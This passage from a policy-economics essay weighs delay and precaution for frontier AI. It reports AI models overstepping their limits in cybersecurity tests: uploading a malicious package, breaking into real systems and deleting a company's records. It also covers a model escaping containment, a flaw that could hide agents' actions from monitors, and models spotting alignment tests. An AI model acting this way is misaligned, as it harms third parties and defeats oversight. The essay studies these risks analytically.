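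Gan proposes a policy called "learn-then-replay". The company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then develops AI at the original pace, a year behind schedule. Computing power quadruples in a year, so repeating the original research takes one-eighth of the total instead of half, and the company can put the rest into safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get no AI services for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, because most of that value comes later.

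The ceiling alone would not bring the risk down to 8%. A total hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months would produce a 77% chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay is much less risky because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. A monthly limit is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on total risk, especially if companies respond by keeping the hazard just below the monthly limit for longer.

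All of these figures rest on assumed inputs, and Gan says they show what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply and are not estimates. The 75% is one of those judgments, but Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the project's judgment that strict government limits on risk would lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan also assumes that the company obeys the rules and that the danger ends with the takeoff period. The comparison between 8% and 75% shows how much a year could matter if these assumptions were right, but it is not evidence that a year would have that effect.

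The best time for a pause depends less on the size of the risk. In the scenario, an extra month of ordinary safety research at the start adds about 0.002 to the cumulative hazard but removes about 0.12 of the hazard still to come. From about month 16, an extra month does more harm than good, because a dangerous model is already running and little development remains for the research to make safer. A year-long pause at the start that moves research computing power into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe to 15%. Waiting is noticeably better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early knowledge becomes less useful as AI advances. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is around month 9.

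*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a company that can get computing power for safety research either by slowing AI development or by cutting services to its customers. Cutting services lets the company keep to its original development schedule. In the model, a limited cut, concentrated early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the full-speed risk is only 25%. Which source is better depends mainly on how much of its computing power the company could give its customers once development is complete. If it could give them most of it, delay sacrifices a lot of value, and the computing power for safety research should come from customers.

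### Counting deaths during the delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the main harm of delaying AI as the deaths that occur in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than humans might cure disease and reverse ageing. Bostrom (2026) compares developing such an AI to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people alive today.

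In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone immediately. Launching it now increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The break-even risk is therefore 97%. It falls to 33% if people would have only 60 years left with superintelligence, so the high break-even risk comes mostly from assuming a cure for ageing.

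The 97% compares launching now with never launching. If safety work lowers the risk over time, a short delay may be better than either. Let *P* be the current chance that a launch kills everyone, *k* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the death rates before and after a successful launch. Waiting a little longer increases life expectancy as long as

*kP* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

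Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces launch risk by more than roughly the share of people who would die while waiting but would have survived a launch. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the two are equal at a risk of about 19%, when another year would save around 2% of the population from a failed launch and lose around 2% to ordinary causes. If safety work removes 50% a year, people should wait until the risk is about 3%.

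The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how strongly the delay depends on this rate.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if the risk is now 20% | Best delay if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays are warranted when safety work progresses at an intermediate rate. Delay is useless if there is no progress, and soon becomes unnecessary if progress is very fast. Caring less about the distant future also favours waiting, because most of the promised extra years are far in the future. With a discount rate of 3% a year and no safety progress, a 50% risk is a reason never to launch.

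Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the advanced system exists and researchers can study it directly. In several versions of the model, it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version, the system would arrive in five years at the normal pace and the risk starts at 20%. If the planner could bring the arrival forward, it would be best to do so immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

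In Gan's scenario, by contrast, the best time to pause is at the beginning. The disagreement is partly about when safety research is most productive and partly about whether an advanced system is dangerous before its developers deploy it. In Bostrom's main model, a finished system adds no danger while researchers study it. In Gan's, operating the system is one of the two sources of danger, so the end of development is the worst time to pause. Bostrom also considers a version in which death rates double once the system exists, and the best pauses are then shorter.

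They also disagree about the effect of computing power that builds up during a pause. Gan's company can use it to keep to its original pace later while spending more on safety. Bostrom warns that progress could speed up suddenly when the pause ends, leaving less time to adapt. Gan assumes the company follows the regulator's schedule, while Bostrom has in mind companies that go as fast as they can. Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, or that development could move to less careful actors.

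Safety tests can shorten the wait as well as lengthen it. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so the tests mostly identify very dangerous systems. Adding them lengthened the average wait in four of eight scenarios and shortened it in the other four, by up to about two years in either direction. The benefit comes from a rule that responds to the test results, which is also the principle behind the adaptive speed limit.

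Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly favours "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One reader of the paper's forum version objected that the calculation sets aside almost every moral and practical problem and has almost no relevance to policy. The reply was that concern for existing people may be one part of a more complex view and is worth studying separately. That is a fair defence of the method, but the calculation still leaves out the losses that most worry many supporters of delay. If future generations count, the loss from extinction is far greater than the remaining years of people now alive, while a delay of a few years does those generations little harm. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, when future generations are counted, even very long delays could be best if they reduced existential risk.

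*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also weighs the risk of deploying advanced AI against the risks of waiting. Its author was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, even for humanity as a whole. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques might encourage them to deploy AI sooner.

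### Growth against extinction

In economist Chad Jones's 2024 model, as Bostrom summarises it, AI raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner chooses how long to keep using it. That choice depends very strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Because the risk is known and there is nothing to learn, the model does not support a novelty premium.

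Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth five times that income, extinction is worth zero, and AI would multiply everyone's income by ten. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (a relative risk aversion of 1), the gain justifies a one-off extinction risk of up to 32%. If relative risk aversion is 2, the limit is 15%. If AI instead multiplied income by 100, the limits would be 48% and about 17%. The second limit rises only slightly because, with a relative risk aversion of 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as income grows.

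The value of longer lives isn't capped in the same way. If AI also doubled people's remaining years, the 15% limit would rise to 58%. Jones likewise finds that much more risk is worth taking if AI lowers death rates. The medical benefits of AI therefore matter at least as much to these calculations as the economic ones. Yet Acemoglu and Lensman leave them out, and neither Gans nor Gan treats them separately.

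The table compares the main assumptions and verdicts.

| Model | What changes over time | What is irreversible | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Years without a disaster lower the estimated risk | Use of AI in some sectors, once a disaster strikes | Adopt gradually, starting with the least dangerous sectors |
| Gans | Use reveals harm | Adoption, in one version | Adopt sooner if use is reversible; otherwise start with part unless the risk is low |
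| Guerreiro and colleagues | Testing reduces uncertainty about the harm | Nothing after a test, since the regulator can withdraw the algorithm | Release at once or test first, then release or withdraw |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both time and use bring evidence | Every increase in scale | Cap the speed of expansion and adjust the cap to the evidence |
| Gan | Safety research lowers the risk | Loss of human control | Pause early for safety research if it is productive enough, then resume the original pace |
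| Bostrom | Safety work lowers the risk while people die of other causes | Deaths, from a failed launch or during the delay | Launch soon if the risk is low; otherwise wait, often only briefly |
| Jones | Income grows while a known yearly risk continues | Extinction | Use AI for longer if extra income keeps its value or AI extends lives |

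## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

The arguments for a novelty premium apply to frontier AI only where the risk is ambiguous, or where the step is hard to undo and useful information is on its way. In either case, the benefits of delay must also be at least as great as its harms. Events in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence for and against each condition. Whether the conditions hold also depends on the decision, since allowing a company to offer a chatbot is very different from allowing it to train a model that might escape human control.

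### How far apart the estimates are

Published estimates of the worst outcomes differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, but the averages ranged from 14% to 19% because a minority gave very high figures. Gan bases a scenario on a worked example from the AI Futures Project, in which the chance of losing control is 75%.

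These figures concern different outcomes and periods, so a regulator can't simply average them, but doing so as an illustration shows how much one high estimate matters. If a regulator gave equal weight to 0.38% and 3%, its best estimate would be 1.7%. Maxmin with weights from 30% to 70% would raise that to 2.2%. Giving just 5% of the weight to the 75% estimate would raise the best estimate to 5.4%, even without ambiguity aversion. For AI, the choice of which estimates to take seriously can therefore matter more than the degree of ambiguity aversion.

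In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Nobody has comparable records or theory for extinction caused by AI, so the estimates are personal judgements that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to use these estimates to justify restricting AI development, and to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

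This is a good objection to precise claims, such as that a 5% risk justifies one limit and a 10% risk another. But a regulator that applies no premium also relies on a best estimate, so the objection doesn't show that the premium should be zero. If no estimate deserves any trust, nobody can calculate a novelty premium, because it compares technologies with equal best-estimate risks. The regulator is then in the position of the vaccine official that Gilboa and colleagues imagined, who can follow a default or assume the worst. For AI, the worst case is extinction, so maxmin with no possibility excluded would forbid almost everything, while the default is whatever companies are already doing. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice avoids both extremes, but it also rules out any burdensome precaution that would help only if the risk were real. Unreliable estimates are therefore a fairly clear reason to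 take precautions that impose little burden, but they don't settle whether to take more burdensome ones.

Access to a developer's confidential evidence doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined such evidence at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders face more ambiguity than the company does. Fuller disclosure would reduce that ambiguity without delaying anything, but it might also help rivals to speed up.

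Some AI risks are less ambiguous than others. A company can count how often people misuse a model it hosts, or how often the model makes a certain kind of mistake. The ambiguity is greatest for events with no recorded cases, such as a loss of control over an AI system.

Ambiguity about capabilities affects benefits as well as harms, because a model that is stronger than its tests suggest is probably both more dangerous and more useful. The earlier example showed that a maxmin regulator may then have no reason for a premium. When the ambiguity is about whether a model will stay within its instructions, greater usefulness does not offset the added harm, because an unreliable model is also less useful.

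### Which AI decisions can be reversed

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, restrict it or add safeguards. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused access to a model trained for long tasks and built new tests after limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure.

Withdrawal has to work when the company needs it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20. In the running example, with research due before the second period, a 10% chance that withdrawal proves impossible raises the required benefit from 1.0 to 1.04, and a 50% chance raises it to 1.18. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now cut off a job's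 model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If that system is reliable, it makes running a model easier to reverse and weakens the case for a premium.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is practically irreversible because anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and run it. But a company can host a model before publishing it, using hosting as a kind of pilot. Suppose hosting the model brings a benefit of 1.2 per period, publishing it would bring somewhat more, and one period of hosting would reveal the true risk. Hosting first is then better unless publishing adds at least 0.23 per period, about a fifth of the benefit of hosting. If there were nothing to learn, any extra benefit would justify publishing immediately.

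That figure falls if hosting reveals little about what people would do after removing the safeguards. It also falls if someone has already published an equally capable model, because withholding one more prevents little harm. But theft can make a hosted model as hard to recall as a published one, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes security controls against it.

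Dependence gradually makes withdrawal more costly, but not impossible. Anthropic already relies on Claude for some of its safety work. In 2026, when it searched about 481 million transcripts for cases of its models reaching the internet, it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. At a minute each, one person would need about 77 working years to read them. In the running example, the premium added to the required benefit is half the withdrawal cost, up to a maximum of 0.3, so a premium that is negligible when a company first adopts AI could become substantial. Maintaining an alternative would keep the premium down.

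Loss of human control is the clearest irreversible outcome, and it could begin before any release. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Its main near-term concern is AI that companies use internally, which could influence the training of its successors or tamper with evidence about their safety. Anthropic notes that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. On that view, monitoring can make some of these acts reversible, and how much extra caution internal use warrants depends on how much of the AI's behavior the company can observe.

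### What companies learned from use

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without authorisation. All four happened during cybersecurity tests. The testers asked the models to retrieve a secret from a target machine and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

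In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded three versions of a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the similarly named fictional target and deleted some of the real company's records.

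Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this severe, and OpenAI's tests had missed the failures of its long-running model. Both cases are evidence that using a model can reveal problems that testing misses, and the findings were useful. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier episodes with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only ones of low severity.

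But much of what the companies learned was what to test for. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. After the incidents revealed this, its researchers built a simulated version that put no outsiders at risk. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. More imaginative testers could have run this experiment before the incidents. Simulation has limits, though. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

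Developers also learn nothing from a system's use until someone examines the records. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after a July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

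The incidents also show a weakness of staged trials, which limit harm only if their effects stay inside the trial, as these effects did not. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

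### What OpenAI's pause achieved

OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, 2026, is a small test of what waiting can achieve. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the pause followed a research model's use of a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before resuming training.

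That knowledge came from testing, not waiting, and required capable models that testers could use under containment but no public release. The pause therefore resembles the one Bostrom recommends, in which researchers already have the advanced system to study. It is only weak evidence for a long pause, since eleven days of finding and fixing security flaws are a poor guide to what a year of alignment research would produce.

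Outsiders have not confirmed all of OpenAI's repairs either. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

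### When tests become less informative

Research can replace learning by use only if researchers can measure what matters. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that such measurement is getting harder. They measure task length by the hours a skilled person would need, and rate a model by the longest task it completes half the time. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months and now reaches up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

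METR also tried tasks that require judgement and cannot be scored automatically. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People therefore still have to invent the tests, while the models they are testing improve quickly. In METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability. They found that newer models are getting better at recognising which kind they face, often because the setting seems artificial or the task resembles a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave well only because it is being tested.

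Weaker tests strengthen the ambiguity argument for a premium because they leave the risk more ambiguous, but they weaken the quasi-option value argument because their results are less worth waiting for. In the running example with irreversible approval, waiting for a test justifies a required benefit of 1.24 if the test is right 90% of the time, 1.12 if it is right 70% of the time, and 1.0 if it is no better than a coin toss. When tests are poor, a delay is worth little unless researchers use it to build better tests.

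Rapid progress creates another difficulty. If the trend continued for a year, models would complete tasks about ten times as long as they can now, so a year-long study of today's models would be useful for later ones only if its lessons carried over. Judging by the incidents, they partly do. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, and it does not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. But it had not expected the behaviour to become as severe as it did.

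### The 2023 pause letter in hindsight

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful AI systems only when "confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. They wanted this confidence to increase with the size of a system's potential effects.

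Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the letter seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers. Eight weeks later, Anthropic disclosed the first three of its incidents. The one from January had already happened when Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote, but nobody knew about it yet.

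The incidents weaken Koh and Sanguanmoo's first reason only slightly. They caused real intrusions and some loss of data, but nothing close to a catastrophe. The second reason holds up better. The incidents involved models that worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours, and it is hard to see how six months spent studying GPT-4 would have revealed those failures.

The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about whether the original worry was reasonable. Suppose that in 2023 one forecaster put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another put it at 5%. The first forecast implied a 97% chance of three years without one, and the second an 86% chance. After three such years, an observer who initially found the forecasts equally plausible would still give the second a 47% chance of being right.

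The value of a pause also depends on when it happens. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing AI development. Gan reports that Amodei thinks current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, a six-month pause would achieve more now than in 2023. Someone could think the 2023 letter was premature and still support a pause in 2026.

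### Rivals and the cost of waiting

Amodei argues for pacing because slower capability gains could give researchers another year or two for alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Based on its estimate of how long the rival would need to catch up, the leader could delay for about a year without losing its lead, but for two years only if the rival slowed down too.

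The pauses of 2026 were short by comparison. Before the September pause, OpenAI had stopped some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks in August. Together, the two pauses lasted about 7% of a year. But companies also compete within countries. When OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

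Precaution is less effective if a rival goes ahead anyway. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will deploy the same technology and cause the same harm whatever the regulator decides, in which case approval at home would add no further harm. In the running example, with irreversible approval and research on the way, the required benefit then falls from 1.3 to 0.65, and the premium over an established technology in the same position falls from 0.3 to 0.15. If the rival is also less careful, or gains influence while the leader waits, the premium could disappear.

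Anthropic uses this argument in its current policy. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is strongest for harms that would affect everyone regardless of who caused them, and much weaker for harms to a company's own customers, which the company can prevent whatever its rivals do.

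The argument also depends on whether rivals would slow down in response to a pause. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing, and OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Neither statement commits the company to slow down alone. But an agreement that rivals could verify would restore much of the value of waiting, so work on verification is worthwhile before anyone decides whether to pause.

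Delay also postpones the benefits. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The skill that helps a model break out of a test environment also helps defenders repair software, and withholding the model delays both uses. Customers' losses depend on the length of the delay. In Gan's scenario, the smallest loss from pausing for safety research and then resuming the original pace is about 4% of five years' services, if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

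Some precautions cause little or no delay. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. That is a substantial expense, but the work continues, and the company can remove the system if it proves unnecessary.

### Premiums already in force

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, than it had used for any earlier model. These safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties, such as biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. It applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out the possibility, although it had been able to for earlier models.

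This comes close to a novelty premium, because Anthropic gave a model of uncertain danger the protection designed for a model known to be dangerous. But part of the extra strictness may reflect a higher best estimate of the risk, since a model that might have crossed the threshold is riskier on average than one that clearly hasn't. The safeguards may also have been justified without ambiguity aversion. In the running example, a safeguard that halves the harm is worth 0.5 per period at the best estimate and 0.95 if the regulator assumes that the dangerous model is right. An expected-value regulator would require it at any cost up to 0.5, so ambiguity aversion changes the decision only if the cost is between 0.5 and 0.95.

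Anthropic took a similar approach to AI that can do AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had judged Claude Opus 4.6 not to have crossed the relevant threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore published a report on the model's risk of sabotage instead of relying on that judgement alone. The extra requirement was for analysis and disclosure, and did not stop the release.

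The company has since changed what it promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company released Opus 4, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. In the current version, effective from July 2026, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. But it separates its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It promises to stay in line with them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The commitment to safeguards therefore remains, but the commitment to hold back development now depends on what rivals do. Anthropic still says it is free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this gives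 outsiders much less assurance than a commitment to pause would.

This matters most at a threshold that Anthropic may soon reach or may already have reached. The policy calls it "dramatic acceleration" and defines it roughly as AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research. For models at this level, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence, since AI systems may by then produce much of the safety analysis and might be able to manipulate it. The standards are thus stricter because the evidence is less reliable, but they are in the part of the policy that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and concludes from METR's assessment that it apparently already has.

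European rules contain a more explicit premium. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance which risks are acceptable and to include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for uncertainty, for example about abilities that tests missed or safeguards that people might get around. The code leaves the hardest question, how large the margin should be, to the companies and the regulator.

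The code also lets a company do without outside evaluators for a given risk if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the full assessment. This exemption does not cover a model unlike any before it. Applying a premium to unfamiliar models is sensible because the premium shrinks as evidence builds up. The trigger for the stricter rules is less precise. OpenAI notes that its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the AI Act, depends on specific legal thresholds for computing power, while its preparedness policy does not. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous or unfamiliar a model is.

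### The premium for each decision

The conditions hold to different degrees for different AI decisions, so tightening limits by the same amount for all frontier AI would be too strict for some decisions and too lenient for others.

| Decision | Can it be undone? | Where the evidence comes from | What the arguments support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting a model for customers | Usually, if shutdown works | Contained tests, then monitored use | Little or no premium on release, but a strong case for monitoring |
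| Publishing weights | No | Research and earlier hosted use | A premium for models more capable than any already public |
| Relying on AI for essential work | At a cost that grows with dependence | Mostly use | A small premium at first, rising unless an alternative remains |
| Training or running a model that might escape control | Possibly not | Contained tests and research on weaker models | The largest premium, if rivals also slow down or are far enough behind |

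For hosted models, aversion to ambiguity could still justify a premium, but the value of waiting could not. A learning discount like the one Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose for drugs is also possible, provided that the harms are recoverable, the company watches for them and the people exposed don't lose on average. The incidents of 2026 cast doubt on the company's monitoring in particular, since one went unnoticed for more than half a year.

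For published weights, the case for a premium is strong for frontier models and weak for less capable ones. A regulator could ask for a period of hosted use before the weights are published, and shorten it for models no more capable than those already available. It would have to judge models by capability rather than release date, because a new model may add nothing to what anyone can already download.

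The last row of the table has the greatest ambiguity and the least chance of correction, but it is also where waiting is most likely to fail. Stricter limits that require better containment, outside review and reliable shutdown would reduce the danger even if rivals carried on. A long halt would be justified only with evidence that safety researchers would use the time well and that rivals would not use it to overtake. Neither the incidents nor OpenAI's eleven-day pause provides that evidence.

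## Whether the arguments prove too much

When electricity, vaccination and the internet were new, nobody could put a reliable number on their dangers, more information was coming, and people who came to depend on them would not easily be able to give them up. If those facts justify a novelty premium for frontier AI, they would have justified one for these inventions too. Most people are glad that nobody held them back, so critics conclude that the arguments prove too much. Techdirt's *New Year’s Message* (2023) quotes a blunt version of this argument by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that the precautionary principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire".

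This objection is largely right that some of the arguments apply to most inventions when they are new. But it also depends on the assumption that a premium would have blocked those inventions or delayed them for no good reason.

### A premium is not a ban

In the running example, the prospect of research raises the required benefit from 1.0 to 1.3. That changes the immediate decision only for technologies with a benefit between those two figures. If electricity had a benefit of 5, it would have passed at once under all of these rules, including maxmin with both models kept, which requires 1.9.

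This reply assumes that the regulator can foresee the benefit. Nobody in the 1970s could have listed what people would do with the internet. If a regulator expects a benefit of 1.2 when the true figure is 5, it will wait for the research, then permanently reject the technology if the chance of harm proves to be 1.9%. Society then loses a net benefit of 3.1 per period. A regulator with no premium can make the same mistake only if it expects a benefit below 1.0. The premium therefore makes a regulator more likely to reject an invention whose benefit it underestimates.

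Even a good rule will delay some harmless technologies. Suppose a regulator faces 100 new technologies like the one in the running example, each with a benefit of 1.2, and half of them are dangerous. Waiting for research delays the fifty safe ones by a period, which loses 55 in total, and keeps out the fifty dangerous ones, which saves 70. The policy is therefore worth 15 more than approving everything, even though a critic could correctly name fifty inventions that it delayed without benefit.

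The safety record of past technologies affects the size of the premium. If nine new technologies in ten had turned out to be safe, the regulator should start with a weight of 10% on the dangerous model instead of 50%. The expected harm would then be 0.28, and the required benefit with research on the way would be about 0.43, so the premium would fall from 0.3 to about 0.15. But nobody would be left to record a technology that caused human extinction, so a good record is less reassuring about extinction than about ordinary accidents.

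Defenders of precaution also cite historical cases. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that governments have more often acted too late than too early. Sunstein cites a collection of such delays that includes asbestos and the hormone drug DES. Both sides choose their cases selectively, since Andreessen's side remembers the inventions that succeeded and a collection of disasters omits the useful drugs that nobody developed because approval looked too difficult.

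### Risks on both sides

The strong form of the precautionary principle calls for strict controls even where the evidence of danger is speculative. Sunstein objects that it "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks too, so the same principle also rules out regulating. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes an illustration in which a government forbids every course of action with a 1% chance of significant harm, so that even doing nothing might be illegal.

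A required benefit can't produce this deadlock, because some benefit is always large enough to justify going ahead. Kaivanto similarly distinguishes strong forms of precaution, which refuse to trade some losses for any benefit, from weak forms, which weigh the expected loss from wrongly blocking an innovation against the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. Under the weak forms, the regulator should allow the innovation if the first loss is much larger, block it if the second is much larger, and otherwise "wait and monitor".

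When the evidence can't distinguish safe technologies from dangerous ones, Kaivanto's middle zone disappears and the regulator avoids the mistake that would lose more. At a benefit of 1.2 in the running example, wrongly refusing the technology loses 1.1 per period and wrongly approving it loses 0.7. The two mistakes are equally likely, so the regulator should approve by this reasoning, which is equivalent to the expected-value rule.

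Sunstein's argument still counts against a premium that a regulator applies to only one option. In the earlier vaccine case, ambiguity aversion gave no reason to refuse, because the virus's risks were as ambiguous as the vaccine's. Sunstein thinks people overlook the dangers of refusal partly because they believe nature is benign and partly because they focus on whichever danger comes easily to mind. That would help explain why countries are cautious about different things. He writes that Europe was stricter about hormones in beef and genetically modified food, while the United States was stricter about mad cow disease and carcinogens in food additives.

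However, the risks on the two sides need not be equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* argues that drilling more offshore oil wells carries a chance of catastrophe, while saving energy carries no appreciable risk. If that is correct, Sunstein's objection doesn't apply in this case. But a regulator can't establish that from a general principle without examining the case.

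Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, applies Sunstein's criticism to AI and concludes that the precautionary principle probably gives no meaningful help. Holding AI back could deprive society of benefits such as better vaccines, and nobody knows whether that loss would be worse than the harm from going ahead. This conclusion is reasonable for a rule that allows only a ban or no limits at all, but it doesn't rule out containment or staged release, which give up much less of the benefit.

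### Novelty is only a proxy

Safety measures can be new too. Suppose a new device could replace the established technology in the running example. Its chance of harm is either 0.1% or 1.5%, with equal probability, so its expected harm is 0.8 per period, compared with 1.0 for the established technology. A regulator using maxmin with weights from 30% to 70% would count the device's expected harm as 1.08 and reject it, so the premium would keep the more dangerous technology in use.

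Old hazards can also be ambiguous. People have drunk water containing arsenic for as long as they have dug wells, yet the American government proposed cutting the permitted level from 50 to 10 parts per billion in 2001, suspended the change and then adopted it after a public outcry. Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that one researcher's estimate of the risk from a carcinogen may be a hundred times another's, because both have to extrapolate from high doses in animals to low doses in people. This problem arises with old substances as well as new ones.

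A regulator should therefore apply the premium to whatever is ambiguous or hard to undo, and use novelty only as a first clue. Quiggin (2023) observes that many people want precaution for new medicines but few would want it for new restaurant menus that meet existing health standards. People already know roughly how much harm a new menu can do.

### Gardiner's conditions

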